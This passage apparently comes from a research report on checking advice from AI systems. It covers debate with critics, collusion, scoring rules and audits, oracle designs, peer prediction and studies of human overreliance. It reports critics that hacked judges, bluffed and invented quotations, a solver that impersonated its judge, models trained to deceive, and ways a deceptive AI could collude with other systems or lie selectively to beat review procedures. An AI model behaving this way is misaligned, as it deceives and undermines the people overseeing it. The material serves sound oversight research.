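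In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which gained whatever the solver lost. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, up from 72.6% without the critic, and did not collapse afterwards. Training on the correct answers instead of a judge's verdicts reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the two methods. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so when to stop training.

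The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think developers should expect debate training to produce judge hacking unless they restrict the players similarly. When instructions and rewards conflicted, the players mostly learned to follow the rewards. The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to object anyway. When they told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned to solve the problems correctly.

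With an even weaker judge, the critic bluffed and made up quotations. Letting the solver reply then made the judge more reliable. Rebuttals added almost nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, where nobody had trained the critics to win. They may be worth the extra effort when a critic has learned to bluff.

### Critics that share a blind spot or a goal

A critic offers little protection if it misses the same faults as the adviser, or notices them but doesn't report them. Suppose three critics each find 80% of serious faults. If they miss faults independently, all three will miss a given fault less than 1% of the time. If they have the same blind spots, all three will miss it 20% of the time, which is no better than using one critic.

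AI judges share many mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models was barely more accurate than the best single model (89.61% compared with 89.55%) because the top judges got most of the same cases wrong. Carro and colleagues found a related problem when seven AI judges discussed a debate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 9% of the time. With different models on the panel, those figures were 11% and 28%. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different persona, which may account for some of the improvement.

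Collusion is a different problem because it requires the AI systems to cooperate. Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that designers can make this very difficult, even for systems far more capable than people. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly, and can succeed even if some refuse to take part. Designers can reverse each of these conditions. They can use many critics with different training and opposing objectives, restrict what the critics can send one another, and have each judge a problem without knowing what happened in earlier ones. If any one critic can expose a fault, hiding it requires all of them to collude.

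This is a good argument against assuming that advanced AI systems will inevitably side with one another, but the experiments above barely tested it. In one, Kenton and colleagues told both the solver and the critic to mislead a weakened judge, though the rewards still set the two against each other. The solver's best accuracy was about the same as without those instructions, but the critic kept inventing faults and the judge became less reliable. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, and they did not try models that had learned to deceive. Most of the experiments also used two copies of one model, which is close to the arrangement Drexler warns against. Opposing rewards discourage collusion within a debate because a critic loses if it lets a false claim pass. They may not be enough if both copies give more weight to a goal outside the debate, such as getting a faulty patch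 installed.

Using diverse critics is also less certain to reduce blind spots than to reduce collusion. Critics from different developers may have learned from much of the same text, and a critic cannot report a fault it cannot detect, even when its rewards oppose those of the AI it checks. AISI lists the independence of evidence from AI systems as an open research problem.

Drexler's design also depends on what happens after one critic disagrees with the others. If five critics approve the patch and a sixth objects, the engineer has to decide whether the sixth has exposed a conspiracy or invented a fault. The engineer can settle this with a simulation if the sixth critic has named the line failure that causes the overload. If the engineer cannot follow the critic's argument, they may well side with the five that approve.

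## Rewards and audits that make honest advice pay

A debate rewards an AI for winning the judge's verdict, so it works only as well as the judge does. Economists have studied other ways to deal with an adviser who knows more than the person taking the advice. Their models show how much an adviser with its own interests will reveal, and how the recipient can change the rewards so that the adviser does best by being honest.

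### Advice that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed an adviser who prefers a somewhat different decision than the principal does and whose claims nobody can verify. They found that the adviser in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose the electricity company has to decide how much backup capacity to buy. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 megawatts, and only the adviser knows it. The adviser always wants the company to buy 10 megawatts more than that, perhaps because its developer also sells generators. If the company believed exact figures, the adviser would add 10 to each. The company would learn to subtract 10, the adviser would start adding 20, and soon the company could learn nothing from an exact figure.

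The adviser can still credibly report whether the right amount is above or below 30. The company then buys the midpoint of the reported range, which is 65 or 15. If the right amount is exactly 30, the adviser would like the company to buy 40, which is 25 away from both midpoints. The adviser prefers 15 when the right amount is below 30 and 65 when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. No finer division of the range works. If the adviser wanted an extra 25 megawatts or more, it couldn't credibly make even this two-way report, and the company would learn nothing.

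According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, an adviser with the same interests as the principal can reveal everything, while the words of an adviser with directly opposed interests are worthless. With an AI, the company also does not know how far the adviser's aims differ from its own, so it cannot work out which reports to believe.

### When silence is bad news

An adviser that can withhold evidence but not fake it reveals much more than one that can do both. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) founded the theory of this case. In Milgrom's model, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is bad for the product.

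Suppose the adviser has run a stress test on its patch, and the company can confirm any score it is shown. An adviser with a score of 95 out of 100 will reveal it. Silence then suggests a score below 95, so an adviser with 90 does better to reveal that too. The same reasoning applies to 85, 80 and so on, until only an adviser with the worst score has nothing to gain by revealing it.

This depends on the company knowing that the adviser has a score. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive can stay silent about bad results. Suppose half of all patches are good and the test gives a clear result 80% of the time. Out of 100 patches, the adviser reveals clear good results for 40. It reports no result for the other 60, 10 of which are good. A patch without a reported result has a 17% chance of being good, so the company can't treat silence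 as proof that a patch is bad. The company can remove this excuse for silence by running the test itself or keeping a log of every run.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes these two theories as the ends of a range, with advisers that can lie only at some cost in between. Certificates move advice towards the verifiable end. For advice without a certificate, the principal can try to make lying costly with scores and audits.

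### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the company asks how likely a patch is to get through the winter without a fault. When the winter is over, it gives the forecast *r* a score of

1 − (x − r)²,

where *x* is 1 if there was no fault and 0 if there was one. An adviser that believes the probability is 70% and reports 0.7 expects a score of

0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) = 0.79.

If the AI reports certainty instead, it scores 1 with probability 70% and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is only 0.70. For any report *r*, the expected score is 0.79 − (r − 0.7)², which is highest at the honest report of 0.7. Economists call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

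Squaring the error is essential. If the company simply subtracted the error from 1, the adviser would do best to exaggerate:

| Report, for a belief of 70% | Expected score with squared error | Expected score with plain error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A proper rule gets the adviser to report what it believes, which may still be wrong. An adviser that knows nothing and always reports 50% scores 0.75 every time, only slightly less than the honest adviser in the table expects.

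### How a score can spoil a recommendation

Scoring works for forecasts that don't affect what happens. But the company uses advice to choose what to do, and then sees the result of only that choice.

Suppose the adviser believes that patch A has a 70% chance of success and patch B only 10%. The company will install whichever patch has the better forecast and score that forecast. If the adviser is honest, the company installs A and the adviser expects a score of 0.79. If the adviser instead reports 5% for A and an honest 10% for B, the company installs B. B's failure is easier to predict than A's success, so the adviser now expects a score of 0.91. The company never installs A, so it never discovers the lie.

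*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example with several experts. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, and it pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. The current forecasts give solar a 67% chance of profit and wind 40%. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 33% chance. If the expert reports this honestly, the company will choose wind, and the expert will earn nothing because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the expert falsely claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company will choose solar and pay the expert for correcting the solar forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues credit the idea to Othman and Sandholm (2010).

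The problem disappears if the company can score advice against something its decision does not affect, as Della Penna points out. Suppose the adviser recommends whether to call in extra repair crews before a storm. The storm will be equally strong either way, so the company can later work out what each choice would have been worth and score the recommendation, even if it didn't follow it. To score advice about patches, the company could replay recorded line failures in a simulator with each patch in turn.

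### Three repairs and what they cost

When the company can observe only the result of its own choice, one fix is to choose partly at random. Chen, Kash and colleagues proved that experts have a strict incentive to forecast every option honestly only if each option has some chance of being chosen. The company could install the patch with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other patch 5% of the time. It would then divide the score by the probability of the choice it made, which multiplies the score for the less likely choice by 20. In the example, an honest adviser's expected score is 0.79 + 0.91 = 1.70, compared with 1.28 for the adviser that reports 5% for A.

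The drawback is that one time in 20, the company has to install a patch that it expects to fail. If it lowers that to one time in 1,000, the scores from those rare cases have to count 1,000 times as much. The company also has to install the bad patch whenever the draw selects it, which nobody should do if the patch could black out a city.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, avoid random choices by giving or selling the adviser shares in the result. An adviser that owns shares wants the company to choose well. If the company sells them at a rising price, the number the adviser buys also reveals how much it expects the choice to be worth. When the result is simply success or failure, one such rule pays

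x − (x − r)²,

or 1 for success minus the squared error of the forecast. An honest adviser that recommends a patch with a probability of success *p* expects *p*². That is 0.49 for patch A and 0.01 for patch B, so it no longer gains by steering the company towards a predictable failure.

However, no such rule can also give the adviser a strict incentive to reveal anything else about the result. Suppose one plan always saves €10 million, while another saves €11 million 99% of the time and loses €89 million otherwise. Both save €10 million on average. The company would probably like to know about the possible loss, but if it rewarded accurate forecasts of losses, the adviser would again favour plans that are easy to predict. The company can instead count large losses more heavily when it values the result, but it has to decide beforehand how heavily.

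Oesterheld and Conitzer add that when there are several advisers, none of them must be able to profit if the project fails. Giving advisers shares also doesn't resolve Drexler's concern, because an adviser that gains from results still gains by getting its advice accepted.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) makes two advisers compete. Each receives its own score minus the other's, and the company acts on the more favourable forecast for each option. If one adviser reports 5% for patch A while the other honestly reports 70%, the company still installs A, and the first adviser expects to lose 0.42. If the first adviser instead promotes patch B by reporting 80%, the company installs B and that adviser expects to lose 0.49. An adviser gains nothing by steering the company towards a predictable failure, because doing so raises both scores equally. The method needs a second adviser that knows as much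 as the first and does not collude with it.

### Finding out who knows more

The company may want to learn from experience whether the AI or its engineers are better informed. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, studied such a contest, in which one side decides, the other recommends, and an observer sees only the results of the decisions. Both sides care only about winning, and one knows everything the other knows and more.

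If the adviser and the decision maker commit to their choices at the same time, some scoring rule identifies the better-informed one in the long run. If one responds to the other, no scoring rule does so in general. But when the choice is between one safe option and one risky one, as in approving or rejecting a patch, a suitable rule exists if the adviser goes first, though not if the decision maker does. The company should therefore record the AI's recommendation before the engineers decide.

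The contest also distorts decisions. Babichenko proved that with two options and simultaneous choices, no scoring rule can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half the value of the best decisions, and tossing a coin already achieves half. Engineers who care about more than winning might do better, but a company that promotes or replaces people based on such a score should expect some of them to start making decisions to improve their score.

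### How often to audit

A company can also audit some of the advice thoroughly and penalise lies. These audits leave most of the advice unexamined, unlike the repeated random checks of a single claim.

Suppose an undetected lie gains the adviser *g*. The company audits with probability *a*, and an audit detects the lie with probability *d*. A detected lie costs the adviser the gain plus a penalty *F*. On average, lying therefore earns

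(1 − ad)g − adF.

Honesty pays at least as well when this is zero or less, which means

a ≥ g / (d(F + g)).

If g is 1, F is 9 and d is 0.8, the company has to audit at least 12.5% of the advice. If a full audit of a patch takes an engineer 40 hours, that averages five hours per patch. Other values show where audits stop working:

| Gain from lying | Penalty | Chance that an audit detects the lie | Share of advice to audit |
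|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 80% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 9 | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 5% | Even 100% is not enough |
| 1 | 0 | 80% | Even 100% is not enough |
| 10 | 9 | 80% | 66% |
| 50 | 9 | 80% | Even 100% is not enough |

An adviser that can choose its lies will choose the ones audits are least likely to detect, so *d* must be the detection rate for those lies rather than an average over past faults. The adviser must also be unable to predict which advice the company will audit.

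Audits may be frequent enough to deter lying and still catch very few lies. At an audit rate of 12.5%, the company detects only one lie in ten. That is enough to deter an adviser that weighs its gains against the penalty. But if the adviser lies for some other reason, or makes an honest mistake, nine out of ten faults go undetected.

### Audits without fines

Robert Townsend began the economic study of costly verification in 1979, with models in which the principal could pay a single agent. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2014), Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman studied what a principal can do without payments when several agents compete for one prize. Their setting is closer to that of a company that can reject an AI's proposal but not fine the AI.

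Suppose three AI advisers each want the only free slot on the company's test network for their own patch. Checking a patch costs 2 and reveals its true value. In the best arrangement, the company picks a favoured adviser and a threshold, say 5, and subtracts 2 from the value each adviser claims for its patch. If the other two advisers' results are both below 5, the company gives the favoured adviser the slot without checking anyone. Otherwise, it checks the adviser with the highest of the three results and gives that adviser the slot only if its claim is true.

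If the others claim values of 6 and 4, for example, their results are 4 and 2, so the favoured adviser wins without a check. If one of them claims 9, its result is 7 and the company must run a check. No adviser gains by lying, because the other two can win only by passing a check, and the favoured adviser's own claim matters only when it would have to pass one too. The company runs fewer checks this way, but it sometimes gives the slot to a patch that is not the best.

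A weak penalty makes it harder to choose well. In Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, the principal can check only after awarding the prize and can take back only part of its value. With many competitors, the principal does best by shortlisting everyone above a threshold and some of those below it, then drawing the winner at random.

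Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, studied a single adviser that always wants to go further than the principal does. They found that when audits are cheap enough, the best rule is for the principal to accept any proposal up to a limit and let the adviser request an audit if it believes the situation calls for more. The electricity company could similarly accept small changes to its settings and audit every large one.

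### Paying for an answer without checking it

Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, used scoring rules to get correct answers to calculations that the principal cannot check. Suppose the company wants to know how many of the 2^100 possible maintenance schedules break no rules. A single valid schedule is easy to check, but no short certificate is known for the total. The company can proceed as follows:

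1. The adviser states the number. Dividing it by 2^100 gives *r*, the share of schedules that are valid.
2. The company picks one schedule at random by tossing a coin for each line, and goes through the rules.
3. It pays the adviser the quadratic score for *r*, treated as a forecast that this schedule would be valid.

The true share is the probability that a randomly chosen schedule is valid, so the adviser's expected payment is highest if it states the correct number. The adviser needs to send only that number, and the company needs to check only one schedule.

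The company never finds out whether the number is correct, so it has to trust that the adviser can do the calculation and wants the largest possible payment. An interactive proof, by contrast, limits the chance of accepting a false claim whatever the adviser wants. Azar and Micali proved that, under standard assumptions, rational proofs can answer more questions than ordinary interactive proofs when the number of messages is small, but that this advantage disappears when more messages are allowed.

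The reward for honesty can also be extremely small. If one schedule in 1,000 is valid and the adviser answers "none", it loses a millionth of the maximum payment on average. An adviser that would rather save the effort may accept that loss. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) measures this weakness by the *utility gap*, the least that an adviser loses by giving a wrong answer. It develops methods with a larger gap, since under many earlier ones an honest adviser might earn only a fraction of a cent more than a dishonest one.

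### An oracle that expects no reader

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their two oracles for an AI that would manipulate people if it gained by doing so. Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer:

1. A person asks about something that a machine can measure later, such as a share price in three months.
2. The oracle writes its answer without knowing whether anyone will read it.
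3. Usually, the oracle is switched off with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. It waits for the true result and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule.

The oracle gains nothing from a manipulative answer, because its reward is zero if people read the answer, whatever happens next, and an answer nobody reads cannot influence anyone. It therefore does best to forecast what will happen if nobody reads its forecast.

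A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is useful for some questions but misleading for others. A forecast that demand will overload line 12 on Friday, for example, lets the company prevent the overload. But Armstrong and O'Rourke also give an example in which a company's profits depend on the published forecast. When they trained a small network on it, the network's error fell to zero when the forecasts stayed hidden, but not when people read them.

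The design suits forecasts better than plans. To learn whether a medical treatment works, people have to carry it out even when the answer is hidden, because otherwise there is nothing to score. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after the first answer is hidden. The first oracle could anticipate this and forecast what will happen if people read the second one's answer, instead of what will happen if nobody reads any forecast. Learning is slow, since a system that hides 1% of answers gets only 100 scored examples from 10,000 questions. The scoring machine must also be impossible to manipulate.

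### An oracle with a short list of answers

The *low-bandwidth oracle* can influence people only by choosing from a list:

1. People write a list of answers, none of which could help the oracle escape its confinement.
2. The oracle picks one, and people read it and act on it.
3. They observe the result and reward the oracle for that answer alone.
4. The episode ends before they ask the next question.

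This oracle can answer questions for which nobody can define success in advance. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is which research project to fund. The funder supports the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, which the funder can judge entirely subjectively. Funding the second project lets the funder see how one of the alternatives turns out.

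The oracle may still make its own answer come true. If it names a share that will rise, investors may buy that share and push up the price. Using several oracles can also defeat the limit on length. Suppose people consider messages of up to five bits safe and split a question with 1,024 possible answers between two oracles. The combined ten-bit message could be dangerous even if each half is harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can break into parts and verify one part at a time.

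A short list also leaves no room for a certificate. "Safe" here means only that an answer does not help the oracle escape, so an answer as short as "Install the patch" can still cause a blackout.

### What a reward means to an AI

The usual explanation for how rewards could work on an AI, which isn't paid in the ordinary sense, is that they act through training. After each answer, a program calculates a score and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If honest forecasts score 0.79 and exaggerated ones 0.70, training favours honest forecasts, even if the model neither wants a high score nor knows it is being scored. In Kenton and colleagues' debate experiments, when the rewards conflicted with the models' instructions, the models mostly learned to follow the rewards.

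Penalties are also easy to impose in training, because they are only numbers. With g at 1 and d at 0.8, a developer who can audit only 1% of answers could set the penalty at 124. But then the model would learn about honesty from rare, very large penalties, which makes training unstable. Very small rewards, such as the millionth of a payment in the scheduling example, would be lost in the random variation of training.

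The case for rewards and audits is weaker once training is over. A model that is always honest and a model that is honest only when it recognises a training question can give identical answers in training, and any scoring rule would then give them the same score. If the company later audits the finished model, a penalty affects the model's behaviour only if developers use the result to retrain it or the model cares about being retrained or replaced.

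A model that aims for high scores fits the economic theory better, but it also has a reason to tamper with the scoring. The solver in Kenton and colleagues' experiments learned to impersonate its judge. Scores and audits can therefore make honest advice more likely, but they don't give the company a limit on the false-acceptance rate that holds for every adviser.

### Scoring models against one another

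All the scoring rules above need a result to compare with the advice. *Peer prediction* instead compares advisers with each other. Qiu, Carroll and Allen used it to train and evaluate language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026).

Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which may be much weaker, estimates how likely one of them was to give the answer it gave. It then reads another model's answer and makes a new estimate. The model whose answer it has just read receives

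log(new probability) − log(old probability).

An answer that raises the probability from 20% to 60% earns about 1.1, while one that lowers it to 10% loses about 0.7. The idea is that an informed and honest answer helps predict what others will answer, including their mistakes. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

Qiu and colleagues proved that if all the models start from the same beliefs and the others are honest, no model can expect to gain by lying. When their starting beliefs differ, this is still approximately true if there are enough models and they are varied enough.

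They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Further training on 120,000 pairs of answers restored most of the lost accuracy. In each pair, the answer with the higher peer-prediction score was treated as the better one. The scores came from a model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the size, and the training did not use known correct answers. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

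Peer prediction also did better at telling honest models from models instructed to deceive when the evaluator was much weaker. It still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the evaluator's size, while ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing against models 5 to 20 times their size. This is encouraging for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, though a model that learned to deceive without being told to may be harder to detect than one following an instruction.

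Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover a model that lies on its own, but the researchers leave collusion as an open problem. In theory, if every model swapped "yes" and "no", their answers would predict one another just as well as before. Models can also agree on a wrong answer by accident. If they all learned the same outdated load limit for line 12, a model that repeats the error may predict the others' answers perfectly.

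## How people judge AI advice, and procedures that help them

Certificates, critics and rewards can improve the advice that reaches an engineer, but the engineer still has to reject the bad advice that gets through. Researchers call accepting wrong AI advice *overreliance* and rejecting correct advice *underreliance*. Experiments have found many cases of both, and a procedure that reduces one can easily increase the other.

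### Approving commands one at a time

Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Unlike an advice-only AI, it runs the approved command itself, but its user has the same choice as the engineer, to approve a proposal or reject it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The company thinks many of them do so by reflex. The figure alone can't show this, because careful users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

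The announcement also describes an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. A classifier, an AI model that reads each command and blocks those that look risky, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

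People caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The formulas for questioning an adviser step by step require a figure for the reviewer's reliability, but here that reliability fell by more than two thirds within a session.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default in a product it sells, so it has an interest in them. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives a less favourable figure: the classifier missed 17% of 52 unauthorised actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. Both posts still recommend human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

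The experiment is good evidence that people stop reading routine requests when there are dozens of them, but it shows much less about an engineer who spends a day on one patch. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, which suggests that they look harder at larger proposals. But they may reject a plan because they dislike it, not because they found a mistake.

### Following an adviser that is usually wrong

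*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult an AI model that nearly always got these questions wrong. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36% of the questions, while those with access to it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

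When no money was at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with it answered 9.2%. Some of those with the AI must have given up a right answer, or one they could have reached, for the AI's wrong one. People with the AI were also much more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 for people without it.

A small incentive helped a little. When people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they consulted the AI less often and got more answers right. But even when reminded of the payments before each question, people with the AI declined to answer only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without it. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically.

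Following a good adviser is sensible, so Marcoccia and colleagues chose bad advice to separate overreliance from sensible trust. Most AI advice is better than the advice they used, and their experiments don't show how readily people would stop saying "I don't know" with an adviser that is usually right.

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. The students then discussed five of them with an AI told to argue for a particular answer. For some students the AI argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations, and for others it always argued for the wrong one.

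In the third of four experiments, the last conversation was about a question that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The AI now argued for the wrong answer, whatever it had done before. The table shows how often it changed the student's mind:

| AI's record in the first four conversations | Students learned the correct answer after each conversation | Students did not |
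|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the AI's influence, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. With feedback, a perfect record made the AI more dangerous when it later argued for something false.

The electricity company may wait years to learn whether a patch was sound. It could give its engineers some feedback sooner by adding old patches with known faults to their work and telling them afterwards which faults they missed.

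### More information without better judgment

Another approach is to show people more of what lies behind the advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. An AI that was right 75% of the time gave a verdict on each. Some people also saw the separate verdicts it had reached from the photographs and from the technical details, some saw a written explanation, and some saw everything:

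| What people saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts added | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Explanation added | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations added | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

People made more correct decisions when the display showed them more, but only because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right. They did not get better at telling good advice from bad. All four groups were right less often than the 75% they would have reached by following every verdict. If people behaved the same way with an adviser that was right only a quarter of the time, the fullest display would lower their accuracy from about 50% to 46%.

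The separate verdicts made people more likely to follow the AI when the two agreed. People seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. Disagreement did not change people's decisions, though it might have made them more careful.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

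*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person check the AI's answer. For this purpose, it matters little whether the explanation truthfully describes the AI's reasoning.

Their example is an AI that says there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall. The path is a certificate with the usual limits. If it crosses a wall, there may still be another way through, and if the AI says that no way exists, no path can confirm this. By contrast, an AI that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might explain itself by listing the factors it gave most weight. The list describes how the AI reached its prediction but gives the reader no way to check it.

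Fok and Weld examined 29 results from earlier studies to see when a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five cases where the AI's explanation let the person check its answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the pair also did better than either alone when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. Five cases is a small sample, and Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations made an answer checkable, presumably knowing how each study had turned out.

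Later research mostly supports them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check details that an AI had taken from science articles. The researchers had made about 30% of the details wrong. One group received the full article, another received the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third group received an AI-written explanation. Both the paragraphs and the explanations saved time. People judged the answers about as well with the paragraphs as with the full article, but they noticed fewer errors with the explanations. An explanation may itself be wrong, so it is weaker evidence of what the article says than a paragraph taken directly from it.

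*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment with a similar result. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when sources were cited or when the explanation contained inconsistencies, which give a reader something specific to notice. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations reduced overreliance only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

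The wording of an explanation can also increase people's trust without adding evidence. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists confident language, humanlike language and calling the AI an expert among the factors that increase reliance. Anthropic designed its classifier with a similar risk in mind. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's commands but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. The classifier performed worse when Anthropic also gave it Claude's messages and tool outputs.

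Some evidence suggests that an explanation can help people judge the adviser even if they can't check the answer, which counts against the strictest version of Fok and Weld's thesis. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites research in which explanations helped people decide when to delegate by revealing how a model's reasoning differed from a person's. An engineer who learns that the AI ignores air temperature, for example, has reason to distrust its advice about heatwaves. But the same paper reports that longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

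### Judging before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting people before they accept an AI's answer, for example by delaying the answer or asking them to record their own judgment first. According to earlier research that Mishra and colleagues cite, this reduces overreliance but takes more effort. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI answers about food science, points out that cognitive forcing encourages people to think again but does not show them where the error is.

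Committing to an answer before consulting the AI is also weak protection against an AI that argues well. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues all gave an answer and a confidence rating before they spoke to the AI. In the third experiment, the AI still talked 42% of them out of a correct answer. When it only stated its answer, without arguing for it, it changed the minds of 17%.

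People who have already made up their minds may ignore AI advice too often if it gives only a verdict. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with a person's initial judgment, people kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong, but adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time if it was right. This reluctance to switch does harm if the AI is usually right, but it helps if the AI is trying to deceive people.

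Another approach is to ask the person a smaller question without showing them the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 difficult questions, of which an AI had answered 46 correctly. Seeing the AI's two best answers helped people with those 46 but made no meaningful difference on the other 76. This difference did not appear when people worked on part of a question without seeing the AI's answers. The electricity company could similarly ask an engineer to look up the rated load of line 12 without mentioning the figure the AI used.

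### Combining independent judgments

Berger and colleagues propose a procedure in which nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI:

1. A person and an AI judge the same case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and this decides it.

Let *h* be the probability that a person is right and *a* the probability that the AI is right. If everyone makes mistakes independently, the procedure is right with probability

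ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah.

The three terms cover the cases in which the first person and the AI are both right, only the first person is right, and only the AI is right. In the last two cases, the procedure is right only if the second person is also right. If each person is right 75% of the time and the AI 80%, the procedure is right 86% of the time, more often than either person or the AI alone.

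Berger and colleagues calculated how the procedure would have done by recombining more than 41,000 judgments that people had already made, rather than testing it on new cases. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and did worse in three. Those three all involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task on which people alone were hardly better than chance. The main drawback is the need for a second person, who had to judge between 22% and 49% of the cases.

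The procedure relies on the AI being right more often than not. It did about 10 points better than the advice method when the AI was right and about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong. The gains outweighed the losses because the AI was right 77% of the time, but they would not have if it had been right only about half the time. People and the AI also tended to find the same cases hard, so their mistakes were not independent. The second person chose correctly 71% of the time when the AI was right but only 47% of the time when it was wrong.

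A deceptive AI could exploit this. If the AI in the example above always gave the wrong answer, the final answer would be right only when both people were right, so accuracy would fall to 56%, compared with 75% for one person working alone. The AI could do more damage by lying only when it expected the first person to make the same mistake, because the two would then agree and nobody else would look at the case.

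The procedure suits questions with a few fixed answers. It suits writing a patch less well, because two engineers working separately would almost never write the same one. But an engineer can judge whether a given patch is safe before learning what an AI reviewer thinks of it.

### An adviser that sometimes declines to answer

If an AI can tell when it is likely to be wrong, it can give less bad advice by declining to answer. Suppose it would answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. If it declines 30 questions, including 20 it would have got wrong, it is right on 60 of the remaining 70, or 86%. People then have to answer the other 30 themselves, and they may also treat the advice they do get differently.

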